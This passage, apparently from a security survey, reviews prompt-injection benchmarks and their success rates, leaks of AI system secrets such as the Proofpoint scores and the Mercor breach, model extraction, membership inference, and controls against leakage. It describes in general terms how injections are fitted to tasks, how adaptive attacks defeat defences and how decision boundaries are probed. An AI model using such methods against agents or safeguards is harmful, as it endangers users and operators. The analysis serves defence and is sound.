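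### AgentDojo and the value of a name

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated environment that many later studies have used. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, in four areas (office software, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking). Pairing these with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, gives 629 test cases. After each test, a program inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

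Ten models from the time were tested with one general-purpose injection, presented as an urgent message from the user. It succeeded in 1% of cases against Command R+, 11% against Claude 3 Opus, 34% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48% against GPT-4o. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions.

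The message addressed the model by name and gave the user's name. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much these names helped by removing them or replacing them with wrong guesses. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on the 16 banking tasks, with an attacker who wanted the user's personal data. Both tests used GPT-4o.

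| Names in the injection | Success, Debenedetti and colleagues | Success, Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both correct | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

In the 2024 test, knowing both names raised the success rate by only 1.9 percentage points. That gain could be chance, since the 47.7% success rate has a margin of error of 3.9 points. A wrong guess halved the success rate. By these figures, an attacker would have to be about 99% sure of the user's name to do better by including it than by leaving it out.

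One likely reason wrong names reduce the attack's success is that AgentDojo's standing instructions include the user's name, so a wrong name contradicts something the agent has just read. But wrong names had little effect in the banking test, which was also much smaller. If it used all 16 tasks with the four versions of the attacker's request, it had 64 cases, so a wrong guess meant about one fewer success and knowing both names meant two or three more.

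In the 2024 test, the wording of the injection mattered far more than names. Three older wordings succeeded in only 4% to 6% of cases on GPT-4o, and anyone can copy a better wording from a paper. The attack succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack tasks, seemingly in part because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned.

In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with average success of up to 70%. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to influence the position if a tool sorts its results by date or alphabetically. Knowing how the agent's tools sort their results might therefore help an attacker, but AgentDojo didn't let attackers choose the position.

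### Knowing the user's task

Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo to test much more extensive knowledge, namely exactly what the user will ask and which files and addresses the agent will find. Their most effective attacker was a language model that wrote injections, tried them on the target and revised them based on the results. In one version, it prepared an injection for the exact task. In the other, it had only a sample of 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and had to find wording that worked across them. Both versions had the tool definitions and the format of the agent's input.

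| Target model | Model writing the injections | Success, task known | Success, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Knowing the task made no difference to the success rate of injections written by GPT-5, but it more than tripled the success rate of those written by the weaker GPT-5-mini against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. This suggests that leaked task details would mostly help less capable attackers, and that capable ones can manage without them.

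The comparison isn't quite fair to the attacker who knew the task, because the other attacker's search took about four times as long per run (2.4 hours against 0.6) and some of its sample tasks were also in the test. With equal search time and no overlap, knowing the task might have helped even when GPT-5 wrote the injections.

The general-purpose injections never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which weren't in the sample. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the attack had adapted to the areas in its sample. If so, knowing what kind of work an agent does would be more useful than knowing the exact request. But a plain instruction almost never worked in the travel tasks on Qwen3-4B either, so these tasks may be harder to attack.

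Both attackers could query the target. To test an attacker who cannot, Hofer and colleagues used Qwen3-4B's parameters to design injections against it, then tried the successful ones on other models. These injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who relies on a surrogate model therefore needs to know which family of models the agent uses.

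### Injections fitted to the task on current models

Gong and colleagues compared generic and task-specific injections on models in use in September 2026. The generic injections were instructions to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password. The task-specific ones were instructions to do a modified version of what the agent was about to do. Some of these modifications were errors, such as scheduling a payment for the wrong day, and others were harmful, such as paying a larger amount. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo tasks.

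| Model | Unrelated goal | Error in the task | Harmful change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |

The results were similar for tasks such as answering questions about a document. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed unrelated instructions in 3.2% of those tasks but introduced the requested error in 36.7%.

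The language model that wrote the task-specific injections was given the user's request, the relevant documents, the tool descriptions and the correct next step. However, its goals were also easier. Getting an agent to schedule a payment for the wrong day achieves less than getting it to change a password, and may be worth nothing to a thief. The harmful changes are a fairer comparison, and for those the task-specific attacker's advantage is much smaller. For Claude Opus 5, it may amount to only a few cases.

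The two kinds of attack also had different tests of success on agent tasks. Most task-specific injections counted as successful if the agent made the right tool call, while the unrelated ones had to change the state of the simulated accounts. The results show that an attacker who knows the task can choose from more goals, some of which the model is much less likely to resist. Gong and colleagues say the results don't show that fitting an injection to the task makes any given goal easier to reach.

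### A public competition and a developer's test

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, most of them from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

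These rates are per attempt, and an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the injection. They knew the exact action they had to cause and which tools the agent had used, but not the tools' full definitions. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers would need separate reconnaissance to learn details such as a particular email's identifier, so they regard the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. No group of participants had less information, so the competition doesn't show how much the information helped.

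Some attacks depended little on the scenario. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. But the person using it still had to fill in the action they wanted, which they already knew. All the harmful actions were related to the agent's task, and the organisers left testing different degrees of relatedness to future work.

Developers run similar tests before releasing a model. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work, gave each its own attack objective, and used an automated attacker to write the injections. It placed them only where an outsider could plausibly put text. The report warns against using this test to compare models, partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. Like the competition, the test measures how well a model resists injections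 in particular settings, but it includes no generic injections for comparison.

### Knowing the defence

An attacker can know everything about the user and the tools without knowing what protects the agent, or the reverse. *AutoDojo* (2026) treats these two kinds of knowledge separately. Its attacker doesn't know which defence the agent has, only the broad types of defence in the published literature and what each tends to react to. The attacker also has to write one injection for many users with different requests, but can try injections on the protected agent and observe the outcomes. As with the PDF detectors, such feedback can replace inside knowledge.

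An attacker who knows the defence can work out which goals to give up. One defence in AgentDojo has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and then blocks the rest. It reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, mostly because many attacks needed the agent to send something when the user only wanted it to read something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

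*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past many defences that had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks. A low success rate among attackers who know nothing about a defence is therefore weak evidence that it will hold after its details leak.

### Which of these facts are secret

Standing instructions often leak. The attacker in *Just Ask* (2026) knows only that the target is a language model behind a chat service, and gets it to reveal its instructions through conversation. The study counts an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different techniques produce similar text. This check is reasonable when the original instructions are unavailable, but a model could give the same wrong answer every time.

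This kind of extraction requires talking to the agent. Anyone can talk to a public assistant, but an agent that processes one company's invoices may respond only to staff. An outsider could question the commercial product it is built on, but wouldn't learn what the company had added.

Outsiders can also infer roughly which tools an agent has. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that an attacker can learn a tool's general purpose from public descriptions, but not its name or arguments. The table is a rough guide to what an insider can know beyond that.

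| Part of the environment | What an outsider can often find out | What usually takes an insider |
|---|---|---|
| User | name, employer, email address | what the user will ask the agent to do, and when |
| Model | the developer or product | the exact version and settings |
| Standing instructions | the rules of a public version | rules added for private use |
| Tools | roughly what they do | names and arguments of in-house tools, and which actions need approval |
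| Data | common formats for email and web pages | internal templates, file names and record numbers |
| Defences | the broad types in use | which one the agent has, its threshold and its exceptions |

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of any entry in the last column except the user's task, which Hofer and colleagues tested imperfectly. *VeriGrey* (2026) comes close for tools by comparing an automated tester that uses the agent's sequence of tool calls with one that doesn't. But those calls give the tester feedback on each attempt, so it is more like an insider who can read the agent's logs than an outsider with a leaked list of tools. A cleaner experiment would give attackers the same goal, target and number of attempts, and vary only whether they had seen, say, the standing instructions.

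The entries probably differ a lot in value. An attacker who doesn't know a tool's name can often rely on the agent to find it in its own input, but an outsider has no such way to learn which requests a company's finance department approves without further checks.

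## How such information has leaked

Non-public facts about AI systems have leaked to outsiders through the systems' own answers, suppliers that worked on them, and staff. There is little evidence that anyone then used the information in a real attack on a model.

### Proofpoint's spam scores

In 2019, Proofpoint's email filtering software for companies wrote spam scores into each message's header, a block of technical details that most readers never open. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, anyone who collected these scores could build a copy of the scoring model and use it to write emails that scored well.

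A sender normally can't see an email's header after it is delivered. But Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that when an email went to an address that didn't exist, some customers' mail servers sent back a failure notice containing the scores. With enough pairs of emails and scores, the sender could train a surrogate model.

Scores are much more useful than verdicts for working out what an email filter responds to. If two emails differ by one phrase and score 40 and 55, the difference gives a rough idea of how much that phrase affects the model's score. A sender who learned only that the filter had delivered both emails would know just that neither had crossed the threshold.

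The researchers who found the flaw worked at Silent Break Security, a security firm. They used what they learned from their surrogate to get emails past the live system, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of a case record from the research organisation MITRE. The record classes the case as an exercise, and Proofpoint's response mentions no criminal use of the method.

Proofpoint rated the flaw as minor, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the researchers had modelled an interim score from one spam engine, and that the product didn't use this score directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient, which would make a copy built from old scores much less useful. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but the argument is plausible. The customers most at risk were probably those who relied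 on the older engine alone.

### Copying a model by querying it

The Proofpoint researchers carried out a model extraction attack, which copies a model's behaviour by collecting its outputs for many inputs. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) call this "model stealing" and use "model extraction" for a related attack, in which specially designed inputs reveal details of how the developers built the model. An outsider who can send queries may therefore be able to approximate the model's parameters and learn something about its algorithm.

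The number of queries an attacker can send is an important limit. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked how many queries an outsider could send to their model. They compared the answers with the number of queries published attacks had needed.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
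|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 16% | – | – |

The other 19% of practitioners didn't answer. The attacks in 26 of the 40 model-stealing papers needed at least 1,000 queries, but only about 24% of practitioners said outsiders could send that many. Grosse and colleagues point out that practitioners who allow unlimited queries could easily add a limit.

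Even a good copy of a model can't fully replace the original. Nasr and colleagues found that a single retrained copy of Gmail's file-type detector was far less useful than the real parameters, even though it had the right architecture and training code. Someone who can only send queries would have to guess the architecture and training code.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. It works because many models behave slightly differently on examples they have trained on, often by giving more confident answers. One common version has four steps:

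1. The attacker trains several stand-in models, and keeps a list of which records went into each.
2. The attacker compares the stand-ins' outputs on records they trained on with their outputs on other records.
3. From this comparison, the attacker works out a rule that separates the two groups.
4. The attacker sends the record in question to the target model and applies the rule to its output.

The results can be hard to use if few of the candidate records were in the training set. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 records and the operator trained on 100 of them. A test that flags 60% of those 100 and 5% of the other 9,900 will flag 60 records correctly and 495 incorrectly, so only about 11% of the flagged records would be from the training set.

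*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* criticised the loose use of the term "black-box". Because of this loose use, published success rates may also overstate what an outsider can do.

The main danger of membership inference is to privacy. If a hospital trained a model only on its own patients, confirming that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient there. Membership inference seems less useful for preparing another attack, because the attacker must already have the record and learns only whether the model's operator also had it. In the StingRay experiments on Android malware, having some of the operator's training apps helped the attacker only a little more than having the same number of similar apps. Learning which of their records the operator used might therefore help attackers only slightly.

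### The breach at Mercor

Companies that supply training data can leak much more than can be learned from a model's answers. Mercor, a startup whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. It confirmed a security breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

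The attackers got in through another supplier. Someone had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that developers use to connect their software to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. This kind of exposure is common, since 88.8% of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey built their models partly with open-source code.

It is much less clear what the attackers took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and, according to The Record, said it had hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Other reports put the figure at four terabytes. According to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the samples that Lapsus$ posted included internal messages and videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor had not confirmed that the data were genuine.

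Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach might have exposed the methods AI developers use to train their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating. Mercor (2026) later said that the effect on customers' information was "very limited", because many customers had the work done on their own platforms. On the same day in June, Mercor sent its experts a *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirming that the incident had affected their personal information.

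The leak of personal data is therefore much better established than any leak of training secrets. Mercor's statement comes from a company that wants to keep its customers, and "very limited" doesn't mean none. But the more alarming accounts rely partly on claims by a group that was trying to sell the data.

The security company Halborn (2026) warns that knowing how OpenAI collects training data could help attackers poison it. The warning is reasonable, because knowing a developer's sources and filters is useful to a poisoner. But Halborn does not report that such an attack has happened.

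Halborn also describes unauthorised users who pieced together a way to use Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Halborn appears to link this to the Mercor breach. If the link is real, this would be the clearest case in this section of misuse following a leak, but one company's blog post is weak evidence for it. The misuse described is use without permission, and there is no sign that anyone made the model err or altered its training.

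Some of the stolen data could be dangerous without revealing anything about an AI system. It reportedly included identity documents and recordings of people's faces and voices, which a criminal could use to make deepfakes. Ben Colman, whose company sells deepfake detection, warned of this risk. Such deepfakes might fool an identity-checking system that Mercor had no part in building.

### Mistakes by staff and stolen logins

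Staff can also leak information by accident. Around the start of April 2026, a file on npm, a public library of software packages, exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Halborn describes this as an accident unrelated to the Mercor breach. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, also says that it wasn't a hack, but that the code could enable future attacks.

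An agent's source code may show how the agent presents data to the model, which tools it has and which actions need approval. Nobody seems to have isolated how much such details help with prompt injection, so it is hard to say how serious this leak was.

An attacker can also use an employee's login without the employee's knowledge. Brett Hawkins works on an IBM team that simulates attacks for clients. In *Becoming the trainer*, he describes scenarios in which the team entered systems used to train models. He lists shared drives, internal websites, public code repositories and deceiving staff among the usual sources of login details.

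In one scenario, the team could download a trained model using an account that could only read files. To replace the model with an altered one, they needed an account that could also write files. Depending on its permissions, a stolen login can therefore let an attacker learn about the system or also change it. Because clients had agreed to all of these tests, the results show that such thefts are possible but not how common they are.

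Theft by employees often becomes public only when the employer sues over trade secrets or prosecutors bring charges. A court may later reject the allegations in a complaint or indictment. Even a guilty verdict establishes only that someone took or misused a secret, not that anyone used it to attack a model.

### Theft for competition and theft for attack

Most concern about the Mercor breach was about competition. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that specialised data from experts is important to the American lead in AI, and that firms like Mercor could be a weak point through which others copy it. The stolen data were allegedly for sale at $1 million, while Mercor paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such data.

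A supplier might also pass on valuable knowledge without theft. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The accusations come from competitors and again concern copying models rather than attacking them.

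Hawkins notes that a thief could use a stolen model to build a competing product or study the owner's strategy, but could also design inputs that evade the model, or add a backdoor and pass the altered version on.

Still, the secrets that matter most to a competitor may not be the ones that matter most to an attacker. A competitor wants a working model or a lot of good data, while an attacker may need only an alarm threshold or a list of the websites that a developer collects. The secret key that protects Gmail's file-type detector would be worth almost nothing to a competitor, but an attacker who also had the parameters could use it to undo the defence. A company that protects its secrets according to their commercial value could therefore leave some of those most useful to attackers exposed.

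### How much access operators allow

Grosse and colleagues asked survey participants what a third party could access. The answers give some idea of how often outsiders can reach parts of an AI system without a leak.

| Part of the system | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Ability to send inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

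Some participants skipped questions, so the rows don't add up to 100%. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send it inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires, while 34.6% gave the access needed for black-box evasion. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice.

They reach a similar conclusion about poisoning. Most of the papers they compared assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Companies in their sample tended to get either none of their data from public sources or a large share of it, and 10–30% was the rarest range. Later evidence weakens this objection. Souly and colleagues created backdoors in language models with just 250 documents, and an attacker who needs so few may not need access to much of the data.

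Almost half of the survey's participants (48.1%) said they had fine-tuned a third party's model. If the original model is public, an outsider already knows a lot about the finished one, even though the operator would say it isn't accessible. The survey therefore probably understates how much outsiders can know.

The survey also covers only access that participants knew about, so it can't show how often insider information leaks. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real threat may be higher. They also asked how secret each system's input encoding was, which would have helped show how often attackers know the features, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

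The survey is also limited because most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and because it was conducted before language-model agents were common. Participants' knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to how much access outsiders had. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend on other factors, such as the company's business model.

### What real attackers seem to know

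If attackers rarely have a model's parameters, they presumably have to rely on simpler methods, and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that they do. In three of its case studies, drawn from industry practice or a competition, general knowledge was mostly enough for the attackers.

In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real incident in which attackers used gradients. They had also examined web pages that a company's phishing detector had classified with low confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They studied a smaller group more closely and found tricks that had been around for decades.

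The third case study was a 2021 competition in which participants tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team was the last, so the number of queries may be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

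At Facebook, a spammer has to get past several layers of filters, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The first layers aim to stop attacks that require many attempts. The system also delays its decision, which makes it harder for a spammer to work out which change made the difference. Experiments that give an attacker instant scores from a single model therefore leave out many of the obstacles an outsider would face.

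Apruzzese and colleagues admit that none of this proves real attackers never use gradients. A successful attack may go unnoticed, and companies don't have to report every attack to a public database. Someone who examined an evasive file might also not be able to tell whether its maker had calculated the changes on a stolen model or found them by trial and error.

Case collections have the opposite problem, because they include attacks by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's collection, and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice. The Proofpoint case is similar. It shows that an attack on a commercial product was possible, but it is little evidence of whether criminals would have bothered to try one.

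More recent papers repeat the argument without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade one. It adds that outsiders can't normally query these detectors, and that the most practical attacks make simple changes without knowledge of the model. Nasr and colleagues also accept that someone attacking Gmail's detector might use trial and error. They expect such an attacker to follow much the same strategy as theirs, but to choose among random changes instead of calculating which ones look promising.

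An attacker who never computes a gradient can still benefit from insider information, such as the alarm threshold or the fact that analysts review uncertain cases. The absence of gradient attacks is therefore only indirect evidence of what attackers know. However, Apruzzese and colleagues think that attackers with limited knowledge are more common in practice, and argue that a defence can be worth having even if it works only against them.

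## Controls that limit leakage, and the case against relying on secrecy

An operator can do a lot to stop non-public facts about its AI system from leaking, but each control works against only some attackers. For example, limiting queries to a malware detector won't slow down an attacker who has a copy and can test files on it in private. Preventing copying also won't stop an attacker who can learn enough from the detector's answers.

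Many of the controls below come from three official texts:

- ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The current version dates from December 2025.
- NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They wrote it for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.
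- NIST (2026) outlines a "control overlay", a selection from its general catalogue of security controls, adapted to AI that makes predictions. One of its two example systems uses sensor data to predict when machines will fail.

The NIST overlay is optional, like the others planned in the series, and unfinished. NIST planned to complete the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* to comply with an executive order, but the project page listed no draft newer than the January outline. Neither the outline nor ETSI's standard estimates how much any control reduces attacks, so evidence of the controls' effects has to come from experiments.

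### A model on shared storage

Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps*, describe an insider attack that a simple access rule might have prevented. It takes place on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of computers, with an add-on called Kubeflow that automates training. The system normally works like this:

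1. A user uploads training data to a shared registry.
2. Kubeflow trains a model and saves it to a storage volume, along with its accuracy on clean data.
3. A separate program loads the model from storage and classifies new inputs.

The insider is allowed to run programs on the same computers, and those programs can read the storage volume. The insider copies the model, uses its parameters to work out which small changes to each image will cause errors, and uploads the altered images to the registry. Bouras and colleagues tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 64%, 48% or 33%, depending on the strength of the attack.

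Kubernetes already lets administrators restrict what each user and program may do, but the researchers tested retraining as the remedy. If the model's accuracy dropped by more than 5%, the system automatically retrained it on attack images. The table shows the results when the retraining images were altered by up to the same amount as the attack images.

| Strength of attack | Accuracy of original model | Retrained model, attacker has the old copy | Retrained model, attacker has the new copy |
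|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 64.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| Medium | 48.4% | 92.9% | 88.6% |
| Strongest | 33.4% | 89.4% | 83.3% |

The last two columns roughly show how much value a stolen model loses when the operator retrains. Against the strongest attack, the retrained model made errors on 10.6% of images if the attacker had the old copy and 16.7% if the attacker had the new one. The old copy was therefore still fairly useful, probably because retraining started from its parameters.

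Retraining doesn't remove the insider's access. If Kubeflow saves the new model to the same volume, the insider can copy it too. The system also can't detect a drop in accuracy without the correct labels for incoming images, which most operators don't have for live data. The tests used a simple attack that calculates each change in a single step, and a more thorough attack might do better against the retrained model.

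We can't tell from this study how much damage the missing access rule caused, because every attacker had a copy of the model. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks on digit classifiers transfer well from surrogates trained on other images, so an outsider might have designed an attack nearly as good. But an outsider would also have needed permission to upload images to the registry, which the insider already had.

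### Limiting access to data and models

The principle of least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their work requires. NIST suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the program that serves predictions and the monitoring software, with each restricted to particular datasets, model files and computers. In the Kubeflow example, this would have prevented the insider's program from opening the model. ETSI also requires separate environments for development, and allows non-public training data to be kept only in the training and development environments.

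If each person's login has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one login is stolen rises with the number of people who have access.

| People who can download the model | Logins needed | Chance that a thief gets enough logins in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 18.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% |

The last row represents two-person approval, where nobody can download the model alone. The real benefit is smaller because thefts aren't independent. One convincing email could trick several colleagues. People also leave passwords where others can find them. Hawkins describes a scenario from client tests in which a data scientist had left the login for a model server in plain text in a file of working code. Anyone who could read that file could get into the server, even if they weren't on the list of approved users.

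Two-person approval stops a lone insider or a thief with a single login, but not two people working together. It also slows work, and reviewers who get too many requests may approve them without looking. Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's outline specifically calls for it. Separating duties has a similar purpose, for example by not letting the person who edits the training code approve the change. As Hawkins notes, training systems often fetch and run the latest code automatically, so an insider who can change the code without review can control the training.

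RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends keeping fewer copies of a model's parameters and letting fewer people access them. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to the parameters of its most capable models and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit works because these files are large. At 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice.

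However, a limit on the speed of copying protects only large secrets. An alarm threshold is a single number, and the key that protects Gmail's file-type detector would fit in a text message. An employee could also memorize which features a detector uses. The only effective access control for such small facts is to tell fewer people.

### Logs, signatures and provenance records

Logs can show which account copied a model, but they don't prevent the copying. ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do. NIST adds automated monitoring of activity around the datasets and the model, with alerts for unusual behavior. Logging and monitoring may deter insiders and help the operator work out what leaked. They are less useful against someone whose job involves downloading the model every day, because another download won't look unusual.

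Logs mostly help with leaks, while signatures help with poisoning. A hash reveals changes to a dataset, but an attacker who can edit both the data and the stored hash can make them match. A digital signature prevents this because creating a valid one requires a private key, which the attacker doesn't have.

NSA recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises the data sign the new version, and keeping a signed change log that people can add to but not rewrite. With these controls, an attacker who breaks into the archive can't alter old data undetected. A dishonest labeller can still sign a wrong label, but the log will show who did it. Signatures don't keep anything secret, and they don't protect against material that was already poisoned when the operator collected it.

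Keeping every version takes up storage, and NSA acknowledges that operators may need to delete old material, which is difficult if the record is permanent. Strict hash checks can discard a lot of good data, as Carlini and colleagues found with web images.

ETSI recommends that developers who use data from the public web record at least its source, such as the page's address, and when they obtained it. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether it is in the training set. But this record would also be useful to a poisoner, because it shows where and how often the developer collects data.

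ETSI also recommends that the companies running a system receive documentation on its training data sources, its safeguards and the ways it might fail. They need this to test the system properly, but it gives each company insider information, and a leak from any of them could help an attacker.

### Withholding scores and limiting queries

Hiding scores would hinder attacks like the one Xu and colleagues used on PDF detectors, but NIST describes others that need only the model's final decision. Suppose an attacker has one input that the model blocks and another that it accepts. The attacker tests a point halfway between them, replaces whichever input got the same answer, and repeats. Ten tests locate the decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attacker can then move along the boundary towards an input that still does what they want.

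According to NIST, recent attacks without knowledge of the model's internals typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If each account is limited to 50 queries a day, 1,000 queries would take one account 20 days. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish in a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the checks on who can open an account.

ETSI requires developers who give outsiders access to a model to protect it against attacks made through that access, for example with rate limits. It also recommends testing whether users can work out non-public facts about the model or its training data from its outputs. These tests should include outputs that nobody meant to publish, like the spam scores in Proofpoint's email headers.

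These controls hinder honest users. A bank that checks thousands of transactions an hour can't work with a low query limit, and an analyst may need the score to decide which cases to review first. An operator can often give scores to its own analysts and only verdicts to outsiders. None of these controls help if the model runs on the attacker's computer, as Chrome's phishing filter did.

### Hiding individual training records

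An operator can also limit what a model's outputs reveal about any one training record, using a method called differential privacy. It adds random noise during training, so that including or excluding one record hardly changes the result. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

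Here $M$ is the training process, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The formula limits how much an attacker can learn from a membership inference attack. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training set. Nothing the model reveals can justify raising that estimate above about 2.7% if $\varepsilon$ is 1, or about 60% if $\varepsilon$ is 5. A claim that a model has differential privacy therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

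NSA notes that the noise added for differential privacy can make the model less accurate and that privacy techniques may take too much computing to be practical. The guarantee also covers only individual records, so an attacker can still learn how the model behaves in general, which is what they need to train a surrogate.

### Sensors, calibration files and recordings

Operators also need to consider information held outside their computer systems. A calibration file records how a sensor's readings differ from the true values, and test recordings show the system's normal input. Engineers may treat both as routine technical files. Neither ETSI's standard nor NIST's outline mentions calibration files, but ETSI requires an inventory of assets, and secure deletion of data and configuration details when a system goes out of use. NSA recommends securely erasing drives that have stored AI data before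 anyone reuses or retires them.

The experiments on cameras and water plants suggest that such files deserve more protection. Attacks that Phan and colleagues designed for the wrong camera processor mostly failed. But many processors are commercial chips, so guarding a company's own supply wouldn't stop an attacker from buying one. Guarding is more useful for custom parts, prototypes and the settings of a particular device. An operator can keep a register of who has each item and wipe it before selling or returning it.

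Recordings are harder to protect because an attacker may need only a small share of them, as Erba and colleagues found with water-plant data. An operator that protects most of its archive may therefore gain very little.

Operators could instead show each contractor only the readings they need. Limiting what the attacker could see brought only a modest benefit in Erba and colleagues' tests. The restriction can also hinder contractors, who may need readings from elsewhere in the plant to find out why a pump failed.

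Some designs, such as laser scanners with random settings and water plants with independent gauges, reduce the need for secrecy.

### Suppliers and staff

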